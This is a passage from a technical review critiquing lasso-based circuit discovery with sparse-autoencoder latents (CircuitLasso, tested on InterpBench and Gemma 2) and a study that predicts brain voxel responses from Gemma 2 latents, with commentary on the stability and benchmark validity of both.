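where H contains the activations of all the components, and each entry of A is the coefficient of one component in the regression for another. Entries that would run backwards through the network stay at zero. For latents, Yin and colleagues fit a separate regression for each pair of layers, plus one from the latents of the last layer to a label.

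Researchers usually find circuits by intervening on the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the model's gradients to estimate how the output would change if a connection carried its value from a different input. A refined version, EAP-ig, averages gradients along a path between the two inputs. Both methods require running the model backwards as well as forwards, whereas CircuitLasso requires only one forward run per text and then a regression. CircuitLasso doesn't always use less compute, because the amount it uses grows with the square of the number of components. For two layers with 32,768 latents each, the regression has to fit about a billion coefficients.

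Missing causes remain a problem. The complete activations of one layer determine those of the next, but an autoencoder reconstructs them imperfectly, and Yin and colleagues average each latent over all the words of a sentence. They acknowledge this and call the regression a surrogate for the network's real computation. They argue that the resulting map is conservative because the L1 penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their origin. The ten-variable example gives reason to doubt this, because the penalty there removes a true edge first.

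One of Yin and colleagues' circuits in GPT-2 small contains a likely false edge, linking a layer 11 latent for hunger and thirst to a layer 12 latent for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry." Averaging over the sentence makes this kind of mistake easy to make, because latents that respond to different words then appear to be active together.

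For the regression from the last layer to the label (whether a sentence is grammatical), Yin and colleagues chose the penalty λ with the highest test accuracy. At that λ, roughly 4,600 latents (about 14%) have coefficients above 0.41 in absolute value. The fit was 95.7% accurate on the training sentences and 72.8% on the test sentences, while a fit with almost all its weight removed still reached 69.1% on the test sentences. Most of those 4,600 latents probably reflect chance patterns in the training sentences, as expected when the penalty is tuned for prediction.

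### What the benchmark can show

Yin and colleagues checked the method against known answers using *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out one task by a prescribed circuit. During training, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of individual components with their values on another input. They penalised the network if a swap inside the circuit didn't change the output as the prescribed algorithm would, or if a swap outside the circuit changed the output.

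The table shows total results for the 16 main synthetic cases, which together have 53 true edges. The times also include a seventeenth task, in which the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

| Method | True edges found | False edges | Errors per case | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 17 | 14 | 3.1 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 27 | 9 | 2.2 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 7 | 2.3 | 16.3 s |
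| No edges at all | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | – |

CircuitLasso was therefore three times as fast as EAP-ig and almost as accurate, as Yin and colleagues say, but neither method was very accurate. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the true edges, and in four of the 16 cases it found none. A graph with no edges would have made only one more error per case than CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso also beat plain EAP, but this is not strong evidence in its favor, because Gupta and colleagues found that these networks have unusually small gradients, which may put EAP at a disadvantage.

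Even a perfect score on the benchmark would be weak evidence that the lasso can find circuits among correlated latents. According to Gupta and colleagues, the way they train the benchmark's models makes the components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A constant cannot correlate with anything, so selecting it would not improve the lasso's fit. In a real model, the irrelevant latents include near copies of the relevant ones and latents that happen to be active in the same sentences, and these are the variables that cause the lasso to fail. The benchmark's components are also whole attention heads and feedforward layers, and Gupta and colleagues did not test autoencoders on it because the models have too few features. They regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, on the grounds that a method that fails it will not be reliable on a large model.

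A more relevant benchmark would add components that vary with the circuit but have no effect on the output. Counting how many of these CircuitLasso selects would measure the risk directly.

Yin and colleagues tested latents on a practical task, predicting people's professions from biographies when gender is a misleading clue. They ranked the latents of one layer by coefficient, identified those related to gender by hand, and set them to zero. On Gemma 2 9B this took 107 seconds, not counting the work by hand, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method called SHIFT. It was also more accurate, scoring 81.5% compared with SHIFT's 77.1%. The result is useful for sparse probes, but it involves no regression of latents on other latents, so it is not evidence that the edges are right.

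### Predicting brain responses from latents

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses latents to study what each voxel, a small patch of the scanned brain, responds to. The data come from eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a brain scanner.

They gave Gemma 2 2B the same sentences and averaged each latent's activation over each sentence, for about 32,000 latents. For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 latents most associated with its response, ran a lasso, and refitted the selected latents with ridge regression. The refit always included surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the sentence was to the model. The average voxel had 18 selected latents, which predicted its response about as well as the model's full activations did.

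Two groups of voxels had known preferences, one for abstract sentences and one for concrete ones. Of the 160 abstract voxels, 156 selected a latent for scenes and locations with a negative sign, which fits their known preference. Latents 44 and 71 were less informative than they looked, because they are active only on a sentence's first token, so their average over the sentence measures how many tokens it has.

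With 200 sentences and thousands of candidates, the selections could easily have been unstable, so Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each.

| What they compared between halves | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The 15 most selected latents (Jaccard similarity) | 0.58 |
| Number of abstract voxels that selected each latent (correlation) | 0.87 |
| Number of concrete voxels that selected each latent (correlation) | 0.85 |
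| Latents selected for one abstract voxel (Jaccard similarity) | 0.24 |
| Latents selected for one concrete voxel (Jaccard similarity) | 0.19 |

The top-15 lists shared 11 latents, and the correlations cover the 19 latents that appeared on either list. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the patterns were reproducible both overall and for individual voxels. The overall claim is fair. For individual voxels, the agreement is far above chance, but if each half selected 18 latents, a similarity of 0.24 means they shared only about seven. The data support a claim such as "abstract voxels respond less to scenes" much better than a list of the latents that drive a particular voxel.

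Adding up the selections over many voxels resembles stability selection, with voxels in place of half-samples. A latent that the lasso picks by accident for one voxel has little effect on the total. But the voxels in a group are not independent, because the researchers chose them for their similar responses, so a chance pattern in the sentences can affect them all. Some latents may also get high counts in both halves only because they are active on many sentences. Repeating the split with shuffled brain responses would show how much agreement this alone produces.

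The most convincing result came from choosing a set of latents on some voxels and then testing it on others. The researchers found a cluster of 32 voxels that fitted neither of the two main response patterns but that a common set of latents predicted well. They took ten of these latents, mostly about people and relationships, and searched 1,490 other voxels for the same pattern of positive and negative coefficients, without using the voxels' locations. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 matching voxels lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with only 20 of the 86 voxels that the ten latents predicted well but with different signs. The other three participants had almost no matching voxels. Neighbouring voxels also respond alike, so the count of 178 overstates the evidence.
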